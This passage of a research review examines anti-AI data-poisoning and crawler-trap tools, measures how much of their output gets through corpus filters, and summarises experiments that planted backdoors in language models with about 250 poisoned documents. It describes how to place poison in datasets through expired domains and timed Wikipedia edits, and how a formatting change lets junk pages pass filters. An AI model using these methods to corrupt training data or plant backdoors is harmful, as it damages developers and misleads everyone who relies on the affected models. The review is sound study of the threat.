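Nightshade's developers could reply that this misses their purpose. Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago group, told Marketplace (2024) that the goal was "to raise the price for unauthorized training on scraped data". They also never promised permanent protection, and warned at Nightshade's release that AI companies would probably find ways around it (MediaNama, 2024). The Glaze Project calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and hopes it will protect artists until law and regulation catch up.

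By that standard, a tool can succeed without corrupting any model, as long as it makes using unlicensed pictures expensive enough. Shawn Shan, lead author on both papers, told The Markup (2023) that the team had designed Nightshade to make good data very hard to separate from bad. LightShed is a serious problem for that design because it separates the two almost perfectly.

A developer would still have to run the detector on millions or billions of pictures, but developers already run automatic filters on collections of that size. The detector might also need retraining whenever Nightshade changed. In the 2023 tests, Nightshade took an average of 94 seconds to poison one picture on a high-end graphics card, because it adjusts each picture hundreds of times. A detector only needs to examine a picture once, so the artist probably uses more computing time on each picture than the developer does.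 Poisoning also affects how a picture looks, and the changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

Cloaking may still be worthwhile for some artists. It can frustrate a copier who doesn't know about the protection or doesn't bother to remove it, and a developer who doesn't screen for Nightshade takes a real risk. The greater danger is that an artist trusts the tools and posts work they would otherwise have kept offline. Hönig and colleagues warn about this, and the tools are popular enough for it to matter. According to the LightShed project's website, Glaze and Nightshade have more than 8.8 million combined downloads.

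### Nonsense for crawlers

Crawler tarpits can use much simpler methods because they only have to keep a crawler busy. Nepenthes generates its pages with a Markov chain, a statistical method that predates modern language models by decades. It records which words tend to follow which in a sample of text, then generates new text by repeatedly picking a likely next word. A few words in a row usually look normal, but paragraphs are incoherent because the words are picked without any plan for the sentence or the page. Nepenthes puts this text into ordinary-looking web pages, links each page to more of the same kind, and sends them slowly so that the crawler has to wait.

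Iocaine filters requests to a real website. It lets human visitors through and sends generated pages to requests that match the owner's list of unwanted crawlers. These pages are even cruder than those of Nepenthes. Zhang and colleagues found strings of words, titles and links, with no article in the body.

They also measured how such a maze affects a crawler. Their crawler finished an ordinary test site after 395 requests. On a local copy of Iocaine, each request revealed an average of 4.37 new addresses, so the list of pages still to visit grew faster than the crawler could work through it. When the researchers stopped after 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were waiting. A crawler without a limit on pages per site could go on forever, but such a limit is easy to set, and any sensible operator would have one. The maze also burdens the site owner, whose server has to generate and send every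 page.

### Fluent text and code with mistakes in it

Unlike a tarpit, Poison Fountain produces pages that read normally and resemble technical documentation or working source code in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, and 98 per cent were unique.

The errors are in the meaning. One piece of code was supposed to save a value if there was one and otherwise record that it was missing, but it did the reverse. The code is syntactically valid, so a programmer could easily miss the mistake. One prose sample was a routine report of a baseball game delayed by bad weather, but one of the teams, the Fort Worth Astros, doesn't exist.

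Three researchers checked 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output by hand and found at least one defect in 68 per cent of them. They agreed very closely on which samples were defective. Among the code samples, 57.9 per cent misused a real programming interface (the set of commands one program offers to another) and 56.7 per cent contained broken logic. Among the prose samples, 41.8 per cent contained invented facts. The researchers found no defects in almost a third of all the samples, so a model trained on Poison Fountain's output would also learn from some good examples.

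Anyone who reads a paragraph of a tarpit page can recognize it as one. Catching Poison Fountain's errors requires understanding the code or knowing the facts, which is hard to automate. Zhang and colleagues gave the same checking instructions to six language models, and the best of them agreed only moderately with the human reviewers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57). Filters that check only form have even less information to use, and most of the code passes them.

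### Fonts that hide the text

A web page stores text as character codes, and a font determines which shape the browser draws for each code. Fonts such as Sans AI, from RMIT University in Australia, and Shield Font use this to show visitors different text from what a crawler saves. In the simplest version, the file might contain "qzx", which the font draws as "cat", so visitors can read the page but a crawler that saves only the file gets gibberish.

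Blind readers also get the gibberish. A screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display, uses the character codes, not the shapes on the screen. In-page search, copying and automatic translation fail for the same reason, and search engines can't index the real words. The author could provide a clean copy for screen readers, but a crawler could usually read that copy too.

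The protection is also fairly weak. Text-recognition software can read the page from a screenshot. A crawler operator may not bother to do this for one blog, but a blind reader has the problem on every visit.

### A maze without false information

Cloudflare launched its own maze, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues class it with the crawler tarpits because it also leads unwanted crawlers through links to generated pages that human visitors don't see. But at the launch, Cloudflare said it didn't want to add to misinformation, so its policy was to fill the pages with real scientific facts unrelated to the site the crawler was trying to copy. A language model writes the pages, so some unintended errors are likely.

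AI Labyrinth wastes a crawler's time without trying to corrupt a model, so it isn't data poisoning in the usual sense. Cloudflare also uses it to identify bots, because a visitor who follows several hidden links in a row is almost certainly not human. A site owner who only wants to keep crawlers away can deter them about as well with accurate text as with nonsense, with less risk to people who later use the model.

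| Tool | Output | Purpose | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Pictures that models read as another style | Stop imitation of an artist | Artists, in time and image quality; copiers who have to remove it |
| Nightshade | Pictures that models read as another subject | Make unlicensed training expensive | Artists; developers who have to screen for it; users of any damaged model |
| Nepenthes, Iocaine | Endless pages of nonsense | Waste crawlers' time and bandwidth | Crawler operators; site owners, who pay to serve the pages |
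| Poison Fountain | Fluent prose and code, mostly with errors | Damage AI models | Developers; people who rely on a model that learned the errors |
| Scrambling fonts | Text that is readable only on screen | Keep writing out of training data | Screen-reader users; anyone who searches, copies or translates the page |
| AI Labyrinth | Accurate but irrelevant pages | Waste crawlers' time and identify bots | Crawler operators; Cloudflare |

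## Does protest material get into training corpora?

Some protest material does get in. Researchers have found output from protest tools in Common Crawl and, in one case, in a publicly downloadable pretraining corpus. The amounts are very small, though, and the companies behind the best-known models don't publish what their corpora contain.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the consequences. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could insert poisoned data at all, and described two ways to do it.

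One attack involved image datasets such as LAION-400M, whose publishers release a list of web addresses and captions without the pictures. Users must download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some domain names have expired, and anyone who buys them can put different pictures at the old addresses. Expired domains hosted 0.71 per cent of the images in LAION-400M. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the dataset, or roughly 40,000 pictures, for about $60.

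The researchers bought a few of these domains for each of ten datasets to see whether people were still downloading the pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message each time, so they didn't poison anything.

False text could also enter training data through Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues studied how predictable the snapshots were and how long editors took to undo bad edits. They estimated that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was about 8 per cent. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's bans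 and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

They found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain method in the two datasets they checked. After their warning, the maintainers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader check that a file hasn't changed. The check is safe but wasteful, because it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes.

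Common Crawl is harder to protect because nobody has a trusted copy of the whole web to compare it with, and legitimate pages change all the time.

### What crawlers fetch and what the archive keeps

Protesters who produce text mostly do something simpler than buying domains or timing edits. They put the material online and wait for a crawler.

Crawlers do fetch this kind of material. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for a company that doesn't exist, with billions of possible pages that software assembled from prewritten pieces. The site answered a billion requests in five months. OpenAI's GPTBot made about 151 million of them and Anthropic's ClaudeBot about 63 million. Silvers attributed another 248 million to the Chinese company Alibaba. But a website's logs can't show whether a crawler's owner kept any of the pages or trained a model on them.

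Common Crawl publishes what it keeps, so Zhang and colleagues used it to trace the output of protest tools. They searched Reddit for public web addresses where people said a tarpit or poisoning service was running, and ended up with eight. They downloaded every page the archive held from those addresses and checked whether each one contained a tool's output.

In its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents of this kind from three of the eight addresses: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a tarpit that a blogger had built, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three addresses themselves.

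The five failures had mostly mundane causes. One site blocked AI crawlers, so it never served them its poison. Another built its pages in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored them without their contents. A third returned only a "too many requests" error, and a fourth served ordinary blog posts. The fifth, which someone had independently set up to pass on Poison Fountain's material, didn't appear in the archive.

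Fourteen documents in six months is tiny compared with Poison Fountain's target of a terabyte a day. That target would be about 15 times the average traffic on Silvers's website if responses averaged 10 kilobytes.

The count of 14 is a minimum because it covers only the project's own address. Volunteers also pass the material on through their own websites, and researchers have no good way to find those copies because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, leaving no recurring phrase to search for. Each error that Zhang and colleagues confirmed by hand appeared only once in the 2,000 documents they collected.

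The total of 564 is a minimum too. It excludes 4,353 documents that Common Crawl stored from two websites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post in the study had disclosed those sites. Including them would make the total almost nine times as large, but Iocaine's output is also the easiest for a curation pipeline to filter out.

### What the filters let through

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 documents from each tool through the filters that developers used to build four public datasets. StarCoder2's filters are for code. The other three datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, are text from Common Crawl, and each has its own filtering rules.

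The code filters kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, nearly the same share as for real source code from the code-sharing website GitHub (95.0 per cent). Human reviewers found defects in 66.5 per cent of the Poison Fountain samples they checked and in 65.2 per cent of those that passed the filters, so filtering barely reduced the share of defective code.

This result depends on poisoned code getting into public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers got their data. Code that Poison Fountain serves to a web crawler wouldn't reach the training data unless someone also uploaded it to a repository. At least one protest tool uploads poisoned code automatically, but the study didn't measure how much poisoned code is in public repositories.

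Survival rates for text varied much more:

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating old books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

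FineWeb and C4 kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary web pages, mostly because all three pipelines discard text that isn't in English, and only 28.1 per cent of the unfiltered web pages were in English. Among web pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb kept 33.2 per cent and C4 kept 46.8 per cent. FineWeb kept a clearly smaller share of Poison Fountain's text than this, while C4 kept about the same share.

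FineWeb also rejects the text mostly for a reason unrelated to poisoning. A single rule about the make-up of a page accounted for 97.2 per cent of the removals. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, and the rule removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. A developer who relaxed it to get more real manuals would therefore let in more poison too.

Filters remove most tarpit pages from Nepenthes and Iocaine, but FineWeb's kept 69.1 per cent of the archived pages from the blogger's home-made tarpit, and C4's kept 63.6 per cent. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt its page format, filled it with their own Markov-chain nonsense and changed one feature at a time. A trivial formatting change raised the share of pages that FineWeb's filters kept from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent, although the text made no more sense than before. DCLM-baseline rejected every page in both versions.

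The filters use only the document itself, but whether a statement is true depends on facts outside it. One Poison Fountain sample mentions a feature of version 3.20 of the programming language Python, which doesn't exist. The feature has been available since version 3.11. Correcting the number would not change the sentence's length, language or punctuation, so a filter that checks only those properties can't distinguish the false sentence from the corrected one.

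Classifiers trained to recognise good pages have the same weakness, and can even score the poison above real pages. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM-baseline's quality classifier on its own, it rated 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English web pages. A classifier that rates educational value also scored Poison Fountain slightly above the text in FineWeb, because text that reads like a manual looks educational even when its instructions don't work.

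The problem extends beyond Poison Fountain. The researchers also tested examples from three published attacks that had changed models' behaviour in earlier experiments. They paired each poisoned document with a clean version, and the survival rates of poisoned and clean documents never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

### One page in FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb itself, because a document that survives a reconstructed pipeline could enter a corpus but has not necessarily done so. The release they searched uses crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so only the Nepenthes maze could have been in it.

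Common Crawl captured 53 pages of the maze in 2025, 36 of them in two of its crawls. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from those two crawls and found one of the pages. It includes the claim that something involving the Red Sox "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. FineWeb's timestamp for the page matches that of Common Crawl's copy to the second, so both came from the same visit.

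One page is also about the number expected from the reconstructed filters, which keep 3.0 per cent of the archived maze pages. A single page is far too little to affect a model, but the agreement suggests that the survival rates in the table are a fair guide to what happens when a developer builds a real corpus with those rules.

Before the study, people on Reddit argued about this with very little evidence. Among the threads with testable claims about the tools' output, 11 contained claims that it passes the filters and 16 contained claims that the filters would remove it. Both claims were true of some of the material.

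### The odds for a single comment

The tools' output sits on websites whose owners agreed to host it. Protesters without a website can still post comments on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach a training corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances that the comment is placed on a site, that a crawler captures it, and that it survives the filters.

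For the first number, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with their own short questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real websites. The extraction program preserved 71.9 per cent of these replacements.

The last number comes from the filters behind Dolma 3, another public corpus. Rule-based filters kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, language filters kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1 per cent of the remainder. Multiplied together, these give 5.5 per cent. The whole estimate is then

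0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent, but the factors in its main analysis produce 0.13.

The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a comment's chance of getting through depends mainly on the page around it. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2 per cent passed, which was not much higher than the rate for poisoned pages. Survival also didn't rise significantly when the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had got through.

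Graf and colleagues used 250 surviving documents as an example target because an earlier experiment had planted a backdoor with that many. If 0.13 per cent of attempts survive, reaching that target would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Most would fail immediately because only about 6,500 of those pages would have any comments.

The estimate is probably too high for real websites. It counts every page with comments as open to an attacker, but many websites require an account to comment. In the researchers' survey of comment systems, only about 23 per cent of pages with comments let people post without one. If an attacker used only those pages, and they passed the later stages at the same rate, the chance would fall to about 0.03 per cent and the number of pages needed would rise to more than 800,000. Spam filters and moderators would reduce the chance further. The sampled pages had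 also already been crawled, whereas a real commenter can't be sure that the crawler will return.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of documents is still about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison applies to an attacker who tries every page in the archive, which no protest group has come close to doing.

The researchers ruled out automated advertisements as a route into training corpora after they examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. Almost 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser would have filled later. They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts as a browser does. Most of the adverts now loaded, but usually inside isolated frames that kept their wording out of the page's text. The little text that appeared in the page came from the advertising software, not from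 advertisers.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers now also have a language model rewrite web pages as cleaner prose before training. To test what this does to poison that has already passed every filter, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what remained.

Random characters survived paraphrasing in only 1.2 per cent of the documents, and a meaningless trigger phrase of the kind a backdoor might use survived in 6.7 per cent. A claim that one company's product was better than a rival's survived in 65.3 per cent. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so it is more likely to keep a claim than meaningless text.

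Rewriting therefore helps least against the sort of false statements that members of r/poisonai write, which are clear and in ordinary English. The experiment didn't include tarpit text, whose sentences use real words but make no sense. A paraphraser might delete those sentences, or might turn them into something that sounds more sensible but is no more true.

### A comparison with Russian propaganda

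Propagandists have got much more material into Common Crawl than protesters are known to have. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. It covers the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish huge amounts of Russian propaganda. Common Crawl contained 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, roughly 70 times the number of documents that Zhang and colleagues found at their three addresses.

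Even this is a very small share of an archive that collects about 2 billion pages a month. But the pages concentrate on a few subjects, such as the war in Ukraine, so they make up a much larger share of the archive's pages on those subjects.

DFRLab also tested whether archived propaganda was in a model's training data. It used the version of Llama 3.1 405B that continues a given text. This is a large model from Meta that anyone can download. DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could reproduce the rest. The test used older material instead of Pravda articles, because most of the Pravda network's articles were published after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

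The model reproduced almost word for word an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Some Chinese propaganda sites could not have entered the training data, because Common Crawl had stored their pages without any text.

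A model that can recite an article has almost certainly trained on it, although the text may have come from a copy elsewhere on the web. Failure to recite an article is weaker evidence that it was absent, since models memorise only a small part of their training data and may not retain an article that appeared once or twice. Meta's filters may therefore have removed the Doppelgänger pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. DFRLab concludes from the result that being in the archive doesn't guarantee being in the training data. That is surely right, but what Zhang and colleagues found about filters is stronger evidence for it.

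DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The prediction is plausible but untested, because nobody ran those 40,000 pages through a curation pipeline or found them in a corpus. If the Pravda pages passed filters at the same rates as ordinary English pages, a third to a half of them would survive FineWeb's or C4's filters, and almost none would survive DCLM-baseline's.

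### The corpora nobody can inspect

All the survival rates above come from public pipelines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish theirs, and their crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's crawler, return more often and run scripts that it ignores. A private pipeline could be stricter, for example by dropping whole websites with a bad reputation. It could also be more exposed if its crawler spends more time on sites like the one for Silvers's fictitious company. DFRLab expects greater risk for smaller developers and those who release their models openly, because they depend more on public crawls and are less likely to check them carefully.

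Some indirect evidence suggests that private filters let junk through. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examines the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models, the fixed list of text fragments, called tokens, that a model reads and writes. Some of the Chinese tokens come from polluted web pages. When researchers gave the models one of these tokens, the models tended to produce related ones, which suggests that the tokens appeared together in the training data. The same tokens appear repeatedly on a polluted Chinese news page in mC4, a public multilingual corpus.

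This pollution is unrelated to protest. Developers usually build a vocabulary from the strings that occur most often in a large sample of text, so a fragment has to be very common to be included. Poison Fountain's errors would never show up this way, because each one is different. No published study appears to have traced protest material into the training data of a commercial model.

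## How much poison does it take to change a trained model?

Researchers have planted a backdoor in language models with as few as 250 poisoned documents. Making a model worse overall appears to take far more. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse overall, but people discussing it have cited the backdoor evidence.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, which came to about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random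 through the training data, and ran every combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the model's writing had visibly broken down.

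The rise was more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but learned the backdoor from a similar number of poisoned documents.

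Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the attacker only needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger corpus is no harder to poison and offers more places to put them.

The pattern also held for a second backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

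The researchers found much the same when they fine-tuned finished models. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor reached a success rate of 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

In the formula, n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Increasing the total from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the predicted number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. The fit is rough, and the researchers warn that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they tested.

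### Why the number hardly changes

Souly and colleagues offer only partial explanations. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The researchers also suspect that a model needs poison in a certain number of separate training steps, because poisoned examples had less effect when many fell in the same step.

It is easier to see why clean text interferes so little. What a model learns to write after a particular phrase depends mostly on the training passages that contain that phrase. For a phrase c, the share that matters is therefore roughly

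q(c) = poisoned passages containing c ÷ all passages containing c

If c is a trigger that appears nowhere else, q(c) stays at 1 however much clean text the developer adds. This is a simplification, because models generalise between similar phrases and training on other text can gradually overwrite what a model has learned. But it explains why the poison's share of the whole corpus can be a poor guide to its effect. Nightshade uses a weaker version of this idea by targeting subjects that appear in few training pictures.

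Adding clean data can sometimes strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German words, but every prompt requesting a list mentioned the name Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, with prompts that mentioned other names or no name, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

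Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. The task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so those lists alone don't show which of the two goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which makes the name the better explanation. When the researchers removed the name from the poisoned lists, the effect disappeared.

This supports the view that a distinctive trigger protects a small amount of poison from dilution. The evidence is limited because the researchers fine-tuned small models and used clean data that closely resembled the poison. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect. The researchers also found that a minimum amount of poison was necessary. In a similar experiment with another small model, 600 poisoned examples produced the planted behaviour in 77.3 per cent of answers to prompts with the trigger, but 100 produced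 it in 7.7 per cent.

### What later training removes

Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor slowly. After Souly and colleagues taught Pythia to switch to German, they trained it on clean text alone for at least another 1,700 steps. The speed at which the backdoor's success rate fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

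Training against the planted behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on examples in which an assistant answered German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. For Pythia, 2,000 reduced it almost to zero. But this test favours the defender, because a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a model into a commercial assistant.

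*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, tested whether the effects of poisoning survive later training. The team assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, and tried to make models produce gibberish, reveal their instructions, comply with harmful requests or favour one product over another. According to Souly and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the one for harmful requests mostly did not. Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results couldn't show whether a larger corpus requires more poison.

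### Changing a preference between brands

Graf and colleagues studied the last of those aims, favouring one product over another, which is closest to what sellers and some protesters attempt. They pretrained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing claims that Citroën is better than Renault, Boeing better than Airbus or Pfizer better than Moderna. The poison made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the training tokens. They tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 52 to 55 per cent of the time.

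The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure. The last two columns describe the models after instruction tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after instruction tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
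| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before instruction tuning, even the lowest poisoning rate clearly shifted the larger models. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect of the highest rate, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The decline is less consistent at lower rates. With 0.001 per cent poison, for example, the largest model kept about a fifth of the effect. The remaining shifts in the two largest models are about one to three percentage points, and with 20 test questions for each pair of companies, some of the variation may be noise.

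These results also suggest that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01 per cent of the data was about 260,000 tokens for the 65-million-parameter model, and 0.001 per cent was about 284,000 tokens for the 709-million-parameter model. The effects were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the second share was ten times smaller. Graf and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test this, but the comparison fits the 250-document result, even though these claims had no special trigger.

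One likely reason is that few web pages directly compare Citroën with Renault, so little in the training data contradicted the poison. A claim that thousands of pages contradict would presumably take much more poison to establish. The experiment also drew each set of poison from only 40 short passages, so even at the lowest rate, the 709-million-parameter model must have been trained on each passage roughly a hundred times.

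### Does the result apply to Poison Fountain?

In the Hacker News discussion that atomic128 started, one commenter described the 250-document study as the research behind Poison Fountain. The commenter asked how constantly changing text could achieve a specific, measurable goal when the documents in the study all shared one trigger. Zhang and colleagues also say that a small number of documents can have a large effect, and give this as a reason to study Poison Fountain, but they claim only that its output may affect a model.

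The study does not support the idea that a few hundred documents can make a model generally worse. Souly and colleagues trained one version of Pythia on about 5,000 poisoned passages and tested it on eight standard benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and general knowledge. Its scores differed from those of the unpoisoned model by no more than one percentage point. Someone planting a backdoor wants this result, since a drop in performance could reveal the attack, but it would be a failure for Poison Fountain.

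Poison Fountain's errors also have to compete with correct text. Another commenter posted a sample of its code that gives Earth's mean radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and subtracts a satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it. The poison would have to compete with every page that gives the right radius to make a model learn the wrong one, and outweigh a large amount of working code to make the model worse at calculating orbits. Even if it did both, the model might be no worse at unrelated tasks, such as writing a database query.

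### How much bad text a model can tolerate

Several experiments suggest that general damage requires a lot of poison, but they used small models, and none used poison quite like Poison Fountain's output.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, 2025) pretrained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with random tokens. When random tokens made up 5 per cent of the data, the models' loss on clean text, a measure of how badly they predict it, rose by only 0.2 per cent. At 20 per cent it rose by about 1 per cent, and training did not collapse. Subramanyam and Chen (*Scaling Laws Revisited*, 2025) also found that models could withstand moderate corruption in experiments on translation and text prediction.

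Random tokens are an easy case, however. To explain their result mathematically, Ru and colleagues assume that noise and clean text never begin the same way, so a model can learn to handle them separately. Poison Fountain's output breaks that assumption, because a faulty program can begin exactly like a good one. Loss is also an incomplete measure of damage. Noise with a narrower, more learnable pattern raised the loss less than fully random noise did, but reduced accuracy on some classification tests by about 1.5 per cent.

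Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how general damage grows with the amount of poison, in models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2. The researchers show that standard smooth models of training would give an a of 2. In either case, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the clean corpus grows, whereas the gibberish backdoor didn't weaken as the corpus grew.

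The law is less firm than the formula suggests, because both C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training. In smaller models, a fell towards zero as training went on, so the damage depended less and less on the exact share of poison. Halder and colleagues also warn that the law may not hold for very small shares, the ones that matter for protest poisoning. They used larger shares than backdoor researchers do because they were looking for general damage. Their poison contained a trigger followed by gibberish or French, so they measured its side effects on ordinary text, not the effect of faulty code.

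Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested errors that look more like real work. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent. When the errors were random, the largest of his main models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59 per cent. When the errors consistently followed one false rule, the same model gave it 48.8 per cent, effectively no preference. The smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in either case.

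Poison Fountain's errors are closer to the random kind, because they rarely repeat. That variety helps them get past filters, but it may also weaken their effect on a model. A single mistake repeated across thousands of documents would probably have more effect, but a developer could find it more easily. Krestnikov's evidence that repetition matters is weak. It comes from one author and very small models, and he used as many wrong solutions as right ones, a far higher proportion of errors than protesters could achieve across the web.

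The evidence that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor is therefore much stronger than the evidence about broad degradation. Souly and colleagues showed directly, in models of several sizes, that a few hundred documents can be enough. The case that general damage takes far more rests mainly on the argument that clean text counteracts the poison, and on experiments with noise. None of these researchers measured how much plausible but faulty code it takes to make a model worse at programming.

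### What the percentages mean for a large model

Even 0.001 per cent of a training run of 15 trillion tokens is 150 million tokens. That is about 89,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, or roughly 3 million short comments like those in Graf and colleagues' study of web pages. If 0.13 per cent of attempted comments got into the corpus, someone would have to try commenting on about 2.3 billion pages, roughly as many as Common Crawl collects in a month.

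If 250 documents were still enough to create a backdoor in a training run of 15 trillion tokens, the attacker would need only 420,000 tokens, or 0.0000028 per cent of the run. But that run is almost 60 times the size of the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used. They found no sign that the number of documents needed rises with scale, but they haven't shown that 250 would be enough for a run this large. A more complicated backdoor might also require more examples than one that produces gibberish.

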